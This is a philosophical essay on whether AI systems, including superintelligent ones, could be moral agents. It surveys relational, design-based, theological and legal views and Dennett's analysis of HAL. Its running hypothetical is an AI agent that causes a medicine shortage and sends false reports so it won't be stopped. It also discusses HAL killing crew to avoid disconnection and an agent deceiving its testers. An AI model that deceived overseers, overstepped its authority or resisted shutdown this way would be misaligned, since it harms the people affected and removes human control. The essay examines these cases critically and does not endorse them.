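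The answer could vary between practices. People might let a machine make promises on behalf of a hospital but not give evidence under oath, and they could make both decisions without first agreeing on what a moral agent is. They could also exclude a machine from some practice for reasons unrelated to its capacities.

The drawback is that questions about capacities soon return. Before letting a machine make promises, people would want to know whether it keeps track of them and whether it would break one as soon as that became convenient. Letting a machine into a practice also wouldn't settle whether it was a moral agent, because a hospital might have good reasons to treat a machine as responsible for its promises even if it wasn't. Behdadi and Munthe could accept this and still say that institutions need to decide which practices to open to machines, not whether the machines are moral agents.

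A stronger view is that moral standing exists only within such practices. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies this view to large language models, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment. If a doctor tells a patient that a drug is safe, the patient can ask for reasons, and colleagues can stop trusting the doctor if the reasons are bad. When a language model produces the same sentence, humans decide whether it is correct, whether to rely on it, and who must answer for the result. The model has no standing to lose because it makes no commitment.

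On this account, standing is a position within a practice, and no behaviour can prove that a system occupies it. Someone may know the law better than any judge without being a judge. Fenoglio concludes that as models become more powerful, wrongly attributing standing to them becomes more dangerous, but they come no closer to having it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems standing.

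If institutions can confer standing, we have to ask when they should confer it on a superintelligent agent. It would be absurd to confer it on Menace. A suitable candidate would presumably have to understand challenges and be able to change its conduct in response, and both capacities are among the criteria for human moral agency. Institutions could also withhold standing out of prejudice, as slave-owning societies did.

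Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, proposes that we stop treating AI as an ethical agent. She describes two views of agency. In the "mechanistic" view, an agent represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on them, so ethical mistakes come from a lack of knowledge. The ideal AI would then simulate a perfectly ethical human, which she says cannot exist. In the "volitional" view, an agent makes decisions according to its own desires, and AI does not qualify. Dai proposes treating an AI system as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims decided what it should do. We can then ask whether that process was legitimate. This question is useful for any AI system, but if a system set its own aims, we would want to know other things about it too.

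### Could the human standard be too low?

In *Only Androids Can Be Ethical* (2006), Joseph Emile Nadeau questions whether humans are moral agents. As Sullins describes the argument, an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, and only an agent that runs on a strictly logical theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises by fixed rules, can do this. Human brains do not contain one, so if moral agency requires free will, humans are not moral agents. Androids with theorem provers would be the first moral agents on Earth.

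Sullins notes a possible reply that people trained in logic may have a theorem prover of sorts in their minds, even if there is none in their brains. Logicians could then meet Nadeau's standard for freedom, but most of the adults whom everyone recognises as moral agents still would not, so the standard seems too high. A theorem prover also has to get its premises from somewhere. If it started from the premise that patients in one region do not matter, it could reason perfectly and still let them die.

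There are less extreme ways to set a standard above the human one. Sullins thinks it is logically possible that some robots will have clearer intentions and a more nuanced sense of responsibility than most people, in which case their moral status might exceed ours. He cites Eric Dietrich's suggestion that we could build machines with the best human tendencies and without the nasty ones we inherited from evolution.

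Arvan doubts that leaving them out would be that simple. He distinguishes three kinds of "artificial moral agent". He uses the term for machines that designers might try to build, and doesn't claim that all of them would be moral agents.

"Inhuman" agents learn or follow moral rules without anything like our understanding of them. Suppose designers tell such a machine to satisfy human preferences except those for making others suffer, and define suffering by signs such as screaming and weeping. It might free every prisoner and stop parents from sending a badly behaved child to their room, because it would not grasp that causing distress is sometimes justified. A more flexible definition leaves more to the machine's interpretation, and Arvan does not think this would reliably prevent inhumane behaviour either.

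"Better-Human" agents, which resemble Dietrich's machines, would understand morality somewhat as we do but without some of our sources of error. Arvan warns that removing some sources of error could magnify others. For example, doubt and tiredness sometimes stop people from following a bad principle to its conclusion, and a machine without those weaknesses might follow it all the way.

"Human-Like" agents would have a moral psychology like ours. They would probably share our moral failings and might well be conscious, with interests and wills of their own, in which case they should have rights and freedoms similar to ours. Designers would then face what Arvan calls the New Control Problem, which is to ensure that humans and these agents have a morally appropriate amount of control over each other. He thinks a solution would need what David Hume and John Rawls called the circumstances of justice,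 the conditions under which questions of justice arise between parties. One of these conditions is rough equality of power, which would be hard to achieve with an agent far more capable than any human.

Arvan's argument is about safety, so it doesn't show that the human criteria misidentify moral agents. An agent can be both dangerous and morally responsible, as many humans are. But the argument does count against assuming that an agent would be morally better for being less like us.

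### Ants judging humans

A superintelligent agent might also have options that human concepts do not fit. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer points out that humans cannot give direct examples of options they could never have thought of, so he imagines ants that have somehow made humans serve their interests.

In one scenario, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they set up enormous anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies and spear them, usually before the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants could not have foreseen this and would not understand it if someone explained it. In another scenario, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They can steer an ant infected with a fungus away from its colony but cannot develop a treatment, and many colonies collapse. In a third, a council of humans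 tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that this question has a meaningful answer.

He is writing about how to direct a superintelligent agent, not about whether it could be responsible, but his analogy also applies to any test of its moral understanding. Examiners can only ask about situations they can describe. An ant checking whether the humans were defending its colony from anteaters would see them killing anteaters and might be satisfied.

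The analogy may exaggerate the gap. As far as anyone knows, ants have no concept of a lie or a broken promise, whereas humans have general moral concepts that they can extend to things their ancestors never imagined. People could condemn computer fraud, for example, without a new concept of dishonesty. Conitzer himself suggests that people who work on aligning AI may be thinking of systems less far above us than we are above ants. The human criteria are more likely to be useful for agents of that kind. Even if the criteria were also correct for an agent as far beyond us as Conitzer imagines, examiners might not understand the agent well enough to apply them.

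### Back to the medicines

For Floridi and Sanders, the agent in the medicines case is a moral agent as long as the ministry can observe it responding to events, acting on its own and learning. The agent is evil if the limit allows no deliberate shortages. The governments could repair it, isolate it or delete it without deciding whether it had a mind. Sullins would also ask whether its behaviour makes sense only if it has a responsibility to the patients or the ministry. The false reports leave this unclear. The agent might have recognised a duty to report truthfully and chosen to break it, or it might have sent them only because accurate reports would have led someone to interfere.

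Under a relational view, the answer might differ from person to person, depending on whether they had come to treat the agent as a kind of minister or as a shipping program. Behdadi and Munthe would have the governments ask whether the agent should hold a minister's position, and whether it should take part in the inquiry into the deaths as a witness, a defendant or a piece of evidence. On Fenoglio's argument, the humans who relied on the agent would have to answer for the shortage unless the governments had created institutions that gave it real standing. Dai would examine how the agent came to be in charge and whether the region that went short had any say.

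Under Nadeau's theory, the agent could be responsible for the deaths if it ran on a theorem prover and had fully thought out its reasons, while a human minister who did the same thing could not be. Arvan's categories would affect what to do next. If the agent was Inhuman, it may never have understood why the patients mattered, but if it was Human-Like, deleting it might wrong a being with rights.

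On Conitzer's view, the shortage might even be part of a plan that no human could understand, and the ministry might not be able to tell whether the plan was good or terrible. The ministry can judge the false reports more easily, because it understands what being lied to means.

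## The case for denying machines moral agency in advance

Many philosophers think we can tell, before anyone builds a machine like the medicines agent, that it would not be a moral agent. They disagree about how much they can rule out. Deborah Johnson argues that computer systems can never be moral agents by themselves. Brey (2014) is more cautious, suggesting that some future robots may resemble human moral agents in how they deliberate about morality, but will probably lack other important features of them. Patrick Hew denies moral agency only to machines built with foreseeable technology. Joanna Bryson assumes that people may well be able to build machines with the necessary capacities, but sees no good reason to do so.

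A single machine that acted for moral reasons and answered for its conduct would prove Johnson wrong. It would also prove Hew wrong, unless it relied on technology that nobody could foresee when he wrote. It would not refute Bryson, because she is recommending what people should build and whom they should hold responsible.

### Rules that someone else supplied

Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, starts with the example of a mousetrap. Some computer scientists would call it an intelligent agent because it senses a mouse and reacts without human help. But nobody praises or blames a mousetrap. The people who designed, built and set it supplied all its rules, so they bear all the responsibility.

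Hew turns this into a general test. Let S be the system we are examining, S′ whatever supplied its rules, S″ whatever supplied the rules of S′, and so on. A system can have several suppliers, so there may be many chains. If every chain leads in a finite number of steps to a human outside the systems already in it, then S is not a moral agent, and the humans at the ends of the chains are responsible for what S does. The test cannot show that a system is a moral agent, because a system it doesn't rule out might still fail to be one for some other reason.

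*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could free its designer from responsibility. Hew argues that it could not, because a learning system changes the program that turns inputs into outputs by means of a second program, which stays as a human wrote it. He finds a similar fixed part in self-modifying code and in evolutionary computing, where a programmer decides how candidate solutions multiply and which ones survive. He also argues that responsibility does not fade if a machine builds a machine that builds another, since a mousetrap is still a mousetrap however many generations separate it from its human originators.

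Ordinary adults pass Hew's test because he counts them among the suppliers of their own rules. One chain of suppliers therefore keeps leading back to the same adult and never reaches an outsider. He gives little argument for this. Parents and teachers also supply many of a person's rules, and people may have fixed ways of learning that they cannot revise. If they do, the remaining difference between people and machines is that no human wrote the fixed part of a person. Whether that difference matters is part of the dispute about free will in designed agents.

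Hew's denial would probably not cover a superintelligent agent that had redesigned itself. He says a system could rewrite its rules, and the mechanisms that supply them, until nothing of the original was left. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine might do this. Hew thought such systems were not foreseeable, and said that new thresholds might apply if anyone encountered one. New thresholds would certainly be necessary, because two crude programs that completely rewrote each other would also fall outside his denial, and they would be no more plausible as moral agents than the mousetrap.

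### Makers' intentions

Johnson's denial has no such time limit. In *Computer systems* (2006), she takes five conditions for action from standard philosophical accounts. The agent must have internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". It must act outwardly, and its internal states must cause the act. The act must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone who can be harmed or helped. Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except the first.

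Johnson illustrates what an intending to act is by imagining two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both have a gun within reach, but only John shoots. The difference, she says, is that John formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but thinks morality makes no sense without it. In her view, computers lack mental states, and even if we called some of their states mental, they would still have no intendings that arise from freedom.

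Johnson denies that machines are morally neutral. If a child is killed by a landmine many years after a battle, nobody intended that death. But unlike a death by lightning, it is partly explained by people's intentions, because designers made the mine explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may no longer know how it works, but they took that risk when they made and released it. For Johnson, designer, machine and user act together, and the machine is never a moral agent alone.

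This is a good reason to keep examining the role of the people behind a machine. The developers of the medicines agent could not escape blame just by saying they had not foreseen the shortage. But their involvement doesn't show that the agent isn't responsible too. An officer who trains a soldier and sends him into a village has a part in what the soldier does there, but the soldier is still a moral agent.

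Johnson's denial therefore depends on her claim that computers lack an intending to act, which her argument does not fully support. Some computer systems behave in ways that their inputs and programs do not fully determine. She replies that we cannot know whether this is, or ever will be, like human freedom in the morally relevant way. That may be true, but it only gives us reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents, while she concludes that they never can be. The same doubt would apply to a superintelligent agent. Its makers would still have a part in what it does, but Johnson has not ruled out that it could form intentions of its own.

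### Judgement without a rulebook

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed two arguments about autonomous weapons that also apply to other machines. The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. "Send every region its fair share of medicine" is a sensible rule until an epidemic breaks out in one of them, and any exception written into the rule will have exceptions of its own. People cope by noticing what matters in a situation, imagining how others will be affected, and revising their principles and verdicts in light of each other. Purves and his co-authors think robots could not have these abilities even in principle.

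Sison and Redín also object to rule-following. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (2021), they argue that a machine can choose the means to a goal but not the goal itself, which its algorithm sets. They contrast ethics with chess. A chess program aims at winning, which is separate from the player and matters only within the game, whereas a person trying to live well aims at being good, and this aim covers the person's whole life. Sison and Redín think a machine whose algorithm happens to contain ethical rules is still just running an algorithm.

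These objections work best against machines whose programmers write down what is right and wrong. Large language models instead learn much of their moral vocabulary from examples, and nobody could list the moral rules they follow. The fact that they run on fixed mathematical operations doesn't show that their moral judgements come from a rulebook, any more than the chemistry of a doctor's neurons shows that hers do. Designers can also start from character, as in *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), which proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition based on virtue theory.

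The complaint about chess programs would also not apply to a superintelligent agent, since by definition it would not be confined to one domain. It might still be unable to choose its own goals. Sison and Redín do not rule out that some machine could. They say they would not hesitate to recognise a full ethical agent in Moor's sense, but they argue that none exists and that one may never arrive.

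The second argument from Purves and his co-authors is harder to answer by making the machine more intelligent, because it grants that a machine might decide as well as a good person, or better. They argue that it still would not decide for the right reasons. A soldier might shoot only legitimate targets in a just war, but do it because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. His conduct would be correct, yet something would be morally wrong with it. A machine would not share his hatred, but it could not act for good reasons either if it cannot act for reasons at all.

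Semler denies that existing systems are moral agents. She argues that giving them moral decisions is wrong even when their outputs are accurate, because it turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. Purves and his co-authors, however, have to show that nothing artificial could have beliefs and desires or treat a fact as a reason if they are to extend the denial to every possible machine. Perfect performance by a machine would not refute them, but they cannot support their claim by assuming that all possible machines are like present ones. Part of their case also depends on consciousness.

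### Ethics as something personal

Robert Sparrow bases his objection on the nature of ethics. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person giving it. For example, someone who has nursed a dying parent can say "let him go" with an authority that a stranger reading the same words from a card would lack.

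In one of Sparrow's thought experiments, a man called Adam is unsure what end-of-life decision to make about his father, so he consults an app that gives ethical advice. Most people would think he had tried to hand over a decision he should have faced himself. Sparrow also regards remorse as essential to moral agency. He connects our understanding of remorse with tone of voice, facial expression and how a person goes on to live, so a machine would not show remorse just by displaying the words "I am deeply sorry".

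Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, grants that ethics is too complex for anyone to assume machines can be moral, but offers a different version of Adam's story. An AI called Hal has spent so long with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam knows his father better than anyone else, but he is distressed, short of time and close to flipping a coin. Asking Hal what Adam would decide, given his own values and his father's, no longer seems like an evasion. Adam is still responsible for the decision, as he would be if he had asked a friend.

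Gogoshin also argues that most wrongdoing comes from selfishness, impulsiveness, inattention and weakness of will, and much less from failing to know what is right. Machines might be better than humans at following their own advice. Remorse may be how humans notice what matters morally and correct themselves, but there may be other ways to do so.

The point about remorse is good, and it resembles Semler's warning against treating everything that accompanies moral agency in humans as part of it. Hal is less persuasive as a candidate for moral agency, because it predicts Adam's values and, as Gogoshin acknowledges, need not have any of its own. Gogoshin mentions that someone might learn something important from a moral message printed on a tea towel. Nobody would call the tea towel a moral agent, so giving good advice cannot be enough to make Hal one.

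Sparrow's argument does not weaken as machines become more intelligent, because superintelligence would not give them the kind of life he has in mind. But a superintelligent agent could have a past of its own. The medicines agent may have supplied a continent for years, kept some commitments and lied about others, and the ministries would have good reason to judge its advice by that record. To exclude it from moral agency, Sparrow needs to show that only a human life, or one very like it, can give moral words their weight.

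### The halting problem

A more technical argument for denial uses a theorem about computers. In 1936, Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols by following a table of instructions, and showed that no such machine can solve certain problems. One such problem, the halting problem, is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

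Turing proved that no program can tell in every case whether a given program will stop. If there were such a program, H, we could write another program, D, that takes a program's text as input and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer. H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

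Applied to moral agency, the argument has five steps.

1. A moral agent must be able to reason its way to a decision about what to do.
2. When a machine reasons about a moral problem, it carries out a computation.
3. No general method can tell whether every computation will finish.
4. A machine might therefore go on reasoning about some moral problem forever, with no sure way of knowing this in advance.
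5. Because it cannot guarantee a decision in every case, it is not a moral agent.

The move from the third step to the fourth is weaker than it looks. Turing's theorem rules out a general method for telling whether any given program will stop, but we can still prove that many individual programs do. A designer could program a machine to deliberate for ten seconds and then choose the best option it has found. That program would always reach a decision, although not always the best one. People do much the same. A doctor in an emergency, for example, has to act before resolving every doubt.

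The fifth step would exclude humans as well. Nobody can guarantee that they will reach a decision about every moral problem, and Adam nearly failed to decide about his father. Turing's theorem applies to human thought if that thought is a kind of computation, and people sometimes fail to reach decisions even if it isn't. Being able to decide in every case therefore cannot be a condition of moral agency. The theorem would also hold for a superintelligent agent, because no amount of intelligence makes the halting problem solvable by computation, but it has little to do with whether the agent is responsible for the decisions it does reach.

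### A status that people can withhold

Bryson avoids these difficulties by treating machines' place in society as a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), she defines a moral agent as something a society deems responsible for its actions. People make both machines and ethical systems, so they can decide what capacities to build into machines and what status to give them. She wants moral rules to be coherent and new ones to disturb existing norms as little as possible. She sees no coherent reason to create machines that would compete with humans for moral standing.

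Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, make a related case against Floridi and Sanders. They think people will decide the status of computers by choosing how to describe and use them, rather than discover it as a fact about the machines. They fear that calling a computer an autonomous moral agent separates it from the people who made it and the purposes it serves.

Johnson later applied this thinking to the "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias's term for cases in which a learning machine does harm and nobody had enough control over it to be fairly blamed. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), Johnson points out that such a gap would take two decisions, one to release machines that people could not understand or control, and another to accept that no human would answer for the results. People could make the first decision without the second, since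 strict liability already makes them answer in law for some outcomes they could not control. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) makes human responsibility its overarching principle and urges developers to settle who is responsible for what early in a technology's development.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, argue that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. In emergency braking, for example, a driverless car may have to act before any human could. Sison and Redín answer that people choose whether to put such cars on the road, just as governments can choose not to lay the landmines they own. However, Formosa and Ryan mainly defend what Moor would call explicit ethical agents, so the two sides are not arguing about moral agency in Semler's demanding sense.

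Bryson's definition has the same problem as a purely relational account, because it makes any verdict society reaches correct. Under it, a society that deemed thermostats responsible would make them moral agents. If moral agency depends on what a being can do, people cannot settle by agreement whether a being has it, just as they cannot settle by agreement whether someone understands French. They can still decide whether to build such a being and what work to give it.

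This makes the policy most useful before a superintelligent agent exists, when not building one is still an option. Afterwards, it would depend on humans being able to control the agent. Bryson assumes they can, because machines are products of our societies and are therefore "subject to human control", but a superintelligent agent might be the first product for which that does not follow.

### Who benefits from blaming the machine?

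Many of these proposals are motivated by a worry that companies would avoid blame by placing it on their machines. The case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation treatment machine, shows how much this could hide. Over two years in the 1980s, the machine massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a badly designed interface and poor investigation of earlier accidents among the causes. An inquiry that only blamed the machine would have missed all of these. Johnson argues that holding humans responsible keeps pressure on developers to make their products safe.

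A machine is also a convenient culprit because it may have nothing to lose. It usually has no money to compensate anyone with, and Sparrow and Peter Asaro have argued that punishing something that cannot suffer makes no sense. If the company behind the medicines agent could pass its guilt on to the agent, the families might receive only an apology from a computer.

But blaming one party doesn't have to reduce the blame on another. When a bank clerk cheats customers and the managers look away, the clerk's guilt doesn't reduce theirs. The families could likewise hold the agent and the company each fully responsible for its own part in the deaths. The worry supports a rule that a machine's responsibility never cancels a developer's, but people can adopt that rule without denying that the machine is a moral agent.

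The rule would matter even more with a superintelligent agent, because its developers could plausibly say that nobody could follow its reasoning. The rule would also have a limit. If the developers had tested the agent as carefully as anyone could and it had deceived them throughout, it would be unfair to blame them as though they had planned the shortage themselves. A court might still make them pay, since they chose to release the agent and profited from it.

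### Denials by churches and legislatures

In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It states that, between a machine and a human being, "only the latter is truly a moral agent", someone who exercises freedom in making decisions and accepts the consequences. The note bases this on a Christian view of the person as a unity of body and soul, with a conscience that calls them to do good. It places responsibility for decisions made with AI on the people who make them.

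The Vatican denies outright that machines can be moral agents, and no improvement in a machine's performance would count against that view. If the Vatican is right about what a person is, its denial also covers superintelligent agents. People who do not share its theology would need other grounds for the denial, such as Johnson's.

The US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in a list of things that includes AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather. These lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about lawsuits on behalf of lakes and animals as about intelligent machines.

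As introduced in September 2025, an Ohio bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, marriage, owning property and serving as company officers. It would also hold humans and companies liable for the harm these systems cause. Such a law could require courts to treat AI systems as nonsentient, but it could not determine whether they are. Even if the declaration were true, it would rule out moral agency only if moral agency requires consciousness.

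It is possible to have legal personhood without moral agency, or moral agency without legal personhood. A newborn baby is a legal person but not a moral agent, while enslaved people were moral agents even when the law treated them as property. Under a law like Utah's, the dead patients' families could not sue the medicines agent, because it would not be a legal person. They would have to sue the company that built it or the governments that put it in charge, and the court could award them damages without considering whether the agent had wronged them.

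## The charge that denial is a failure of imagination

Some people suspect that anyone who says no machine could ever be a moral agent lacks imagination. They think the denier tries to picture a machine that meets the criteria for moral agency, fails, and takes this failure as proof that no such machine is possible. This charge is about how someone reached a conclusion, so it can be fair even when the conclusion is true. For example, a child who thinks there is no largest number because they cannot picture one is right, but their reason does not prove it.

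The philosopher Don Howard comes close to making this charge in *Can Machines Become Moral?*, an essay on the website Big Questions Online, though he doesn't accuse anyone of lacking imagination. He observes that some people ask whether machines can become moral only to answer "No" immediately, usually without waiting for evidence. They may say that robots cannot be conscious or understand emotions. Howard replies that what AI can do is always an empirical question. He says we don't know whether robots will ever deserve the same moral standing as humans.

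In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) makes the related complaint that some philosophers, notably John Searle, use consciousness to demand a vague "something" that machines by definition can never have. Such a philosopher may easily imagine a capable machine but will still deny that any machine meets this demand.

Howard's reply addresses only whether a machine can understand emotions, which engineers might discover. Howard deliberately sets aside whether a moral agent has to understand them, a question experiments can't settle. Someone who denies that machines can be moral agents could therefore be wrong about what machines can do, what moral agency requires, or both.

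### Mary and the blue banana

Daniel Dennett did much to popularise the phrase "failure of imagination" in philosophy, through his writing about colour vision. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he discusses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Most people feel sure that she would learn something when she first saw a red rose. Jackson concluded that there must be more to know than the physical facts.

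Dennett replies that hardly anyone has imagined what Jackson asked them to. They have pictured someone who merely knows a great deal about colour, and such a person would be surprised. In Dennett's version, Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana. She notices at once, because she had already worked out exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system. Dennett says the usual story proves nothing and leads philosophers into "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity", though he doesn't say his own version proves that Mary would learn nothing.

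People might make the same mistake about a superintelligent agent. When they consider whether it could be a moral agent, they may picture a faster chatbot or a shipping program with more data. They may be right that such a system is not a moral agent, but the question was about a superintelligent one.

People can also think they have imagined something when they have not. Dennett complains elsewhere about the "persistent mis-imagination" of zombies by people who believe they can picture these hypothetical beings, which behave just like conscious people but experience nothing. If he is right, seeming to imagine a thing is weak evidence that it is possible, just as failing to imagine it is weak evidence that it is impossible.

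### What HAL would need to be guilty of murder

One way to rely less on mental pictures is to list what a machine would need to be a moral agent. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020) does this for HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and kills four of its crew. Dennett drafted the essay in 1996, soon after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match it went on to lose.

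In English and American law, murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which can consist of certain purposes and beliefs and does not require feelings. Courts do not excuse killers for being cold-blooded, and Dennett thinks that Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*, would easily meet the requirement. He also thinks that many computer programs already have basic purposes and beliefs. He calls the chess computer Deep Blue an "intentional system", meaning that we can predict and explain what it does by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He credits Deep Blue rather than its designers with beating Kasparov, because the designers did not find the winning moves, just as we credit Kasparov rather than his teachers with his victories.

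Yet Deep Blue could not be guilty of anything. It could not consider cheating, and nothing else it could do on a chessboard would be morally wrong. A human grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save someone's life, or deserve blame for refusing to. To face such a choice, Deep Blue would have to perceive the world beyond the board and respond to it in time.

It would also need what Dennett calls higher-order intentionality, which includes beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. He considers this necessary for moral responsibility. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers built in that policy. It cannot discuss its play or criticise the way it evaluates positions.

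HAL seems able to do this. It says it has never seen anything quite like a puzzle it faces, so it notices that the situation is new as well as reacting to it. It admits to a suspicion it cannot shake off. It also assures Dave, the astronaut who later disconnects it, that it is still enthusiastic about the mission. Dennett points out that a being able to mean such a statement could also make it insincerely.

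HAL would also need to know enough about human life to have some empathy. Dennett requires only a little, since we hold people responsible even when they are very bad at imagining how others feel. HAL would not need a human body, except perhaps as a practical way of learning about the world.

Even if HAL met all these conditions, it might have a defence. It might have gone insane or been brainwashed by its training. Dennett thinks whether the training counts as brainwashing depends on whether new evidence and good reasons could still change HAL's mind. HAL might also have acted under duress, since the astronauts were planning to disconnect it and perhaps nobody had told it that they could reverse this. Dennett does not reach a verdict, but he considers defences that a lawyer might offer for a human and that would make no sense for Deep Blue.

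To consider whether HAL is possible, Dennett describes seven versions of it, starting with an ordinary man hiding behind the machinery. Later versions include a human brain in a vat and a software copy of a brain, and the last is the HAL of the story, which has never had a body. Readers who cannot picture that HAL as responsible can start with the man and ask which change would remove his responsibility. Dennett concludes that building HAL would be a colossal job but finds no principle that rules it out.

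Dennett's own imagination had limits. He thought that in practice a machine could acquire enough knowledge of the world only through years of learning in a body, and he backed Cog, a humanoid robot that a team at MIT was building. Language models have since learned much of that knowledge from text.

Some philosophers would say that Dennett attributes beliefs too easily. Semler argues that existing AI systems lack mental states even on "interpretivist" views, which, like Dennett's, connect having beliefs with how we can best make sense of behaviour. Dennett's list is still useful for the medicines case. Unlike Deep Blue, the medicines agent can do serious wrong, at least if it is a moral agent. Hiding the shortage suggests that it can represent what the ministry believes. It is less clear whether it can examine its own aims and change them. If its training left it unable to respond to any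 reason for sending the medicines, it might have the brainwashing defence.

### Predictions about what machines would never do

Past predictions give the charge some support. Howard recalls that in the 1830s Auguste Comte declared that science could never discover the chemical make-up of the sun. At about the same time, scientists were developing a way to do it by analysing light. Howard also mentions the claim, common in the 1960s and 1970s, that computers would never master natural language.

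AI systems have since gone well beyond that. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

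This record is good reason to distrust anyone who says "never" only because they cannot see how something could happen. But some claims of impossibility have held up. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, for example, and physics explains why. Comte had no such explanation. He knew of no method that would work and concluded that none could exist.

The failed predictions were also mostly about performance, and moral agency may require more than that. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), the philosopher Colin Allen wrote that machines able to follow moral principles, let alone understand them, still seemed very remote. Semler grants that some AI systems use moral concepts accurately, which is at least part of following such principles, but whether any machine understands those principles is still disputed.

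The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI research, compared its optimists to someone who climbs a tree and reports steady progress towards the moon. The climber is getting closer, but will never reach the moon that way. Alan Winfield makes a similar point about Moor's four kinds of ethical agent in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). He says engineers had arguably built a few simple explicit ethical agents, but denies that this meant full ethical agents were close, because the steps between Moor's kinds are not equally large.

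The comparison with the tree works only if we know that the current route can't lead to moral agency. Nobody has measured how far away moral agency is, as we have with the moon. Winfield himself thinks that a full ethical agent would almost certainly need artificial general intelligence. In that case, progress in general ability would remove at least one obstacle. It should also help a machine apply moral concepts to unfamiliar cases, since that is partly a matter of skill, though it might not help make the machine conscious.

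### Groups that people once excluded

Gordon argues that dominant groups have repeatedly denied full moral status to people they saw as "the other", including African Americans, Jews, Sinti and Roma, and women. He warns against doing the same to artificial beings that can reason about morality and make their own decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a moral circle that widened in the twentieth century, as the rights of ethnic minorities, women, LGBTQ+ people and even animals were increasingly recognized, and suggests that the circle may one day include intelligent machines.

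This history shows that people can deny the obvious when they profit from doing so. Enslaved people reasoned, made promises and argued for their freedom in front of those who claimed they were inferior. But people are sincerely unsure whether machines have the relevant capacities. The wrongness of past exclusions cannot settle that question, because the same reasoning would show that we unjustly exclude cash machines.

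Much of this history also concerns who could be wronged, which is a separate question from who was a moral agent. Slave-owning societies often accepted, when it suited them, that enslaved people were moral agents. The law denied a slave protection and freedom but punished him for violence against others, and in 1788 James Madison pointed out in *The Federalist* that this punishment treated him as a "moral person".

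People have also made the opposite mistake about moral agency. In 1386, a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow executed for killing a child. If the court held the sow guilty in the same way it would a person, it mistook her for a moral agent. Together, these cases give us reason to be suspicious of whoever benefits from a verdict about machines, whether or not the verdict counts machines as moral agents.

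### Intuitions about strange minds

People form their intuitions about responsibility by dealing with other humans. Semler's doubts about judging TJ by intuition extend to AI, since people disagree widely about what AI systems can do. A superintelligent agent could be stranger than any of these systems, so "It just seems impossible" is a poor reason to deny that it could be a moral agent.

The intuition that a machine is a moral agent is no more reliable than the intuition that it isn't, because both come from experience with humans. If intuitions about strange minds are unreliable, we should reserve judgement or look for criteria that do not depend on them, rather than trust only the intuitions that favour machines.

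If we can imagine something and describe it in detail without contradiction, we still have some reason to think it is possible. Mind Matters (2019), an online publication sceptical of AI, warns that people can imagine a machine closing the gap with human minds just as they can imagine a squared circle. A vague picture can hide an impossibility. But there is a proof that nobody can square a circle with a ruler and compass, and someone who thinks moral machines are impossible in the same way needs an equally clear explanation.

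### The human inside the imagined machine

People who find it easy to imagine a machine as a moral agent may be picturing a human with metal parts. When the robot Sophia told an audience "I loved you all", a reporter quoted by Mind Matters wrote that "Sophia loved us all", although a machine can say those words without loving anyone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several prominent researchers have criticised Sophia's makers for presenting it as much more humanlike than it is.

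Dennett cites a 1981 report in a Philadelphia newspaper that a malfunctioning robotic arm at a Japanese factory had pushed a repairman against a machine that crushed him. Machines kill workers somewhere every day, but he thinks this accident made the news abroad because people imagined that a robot might have evil intentions.

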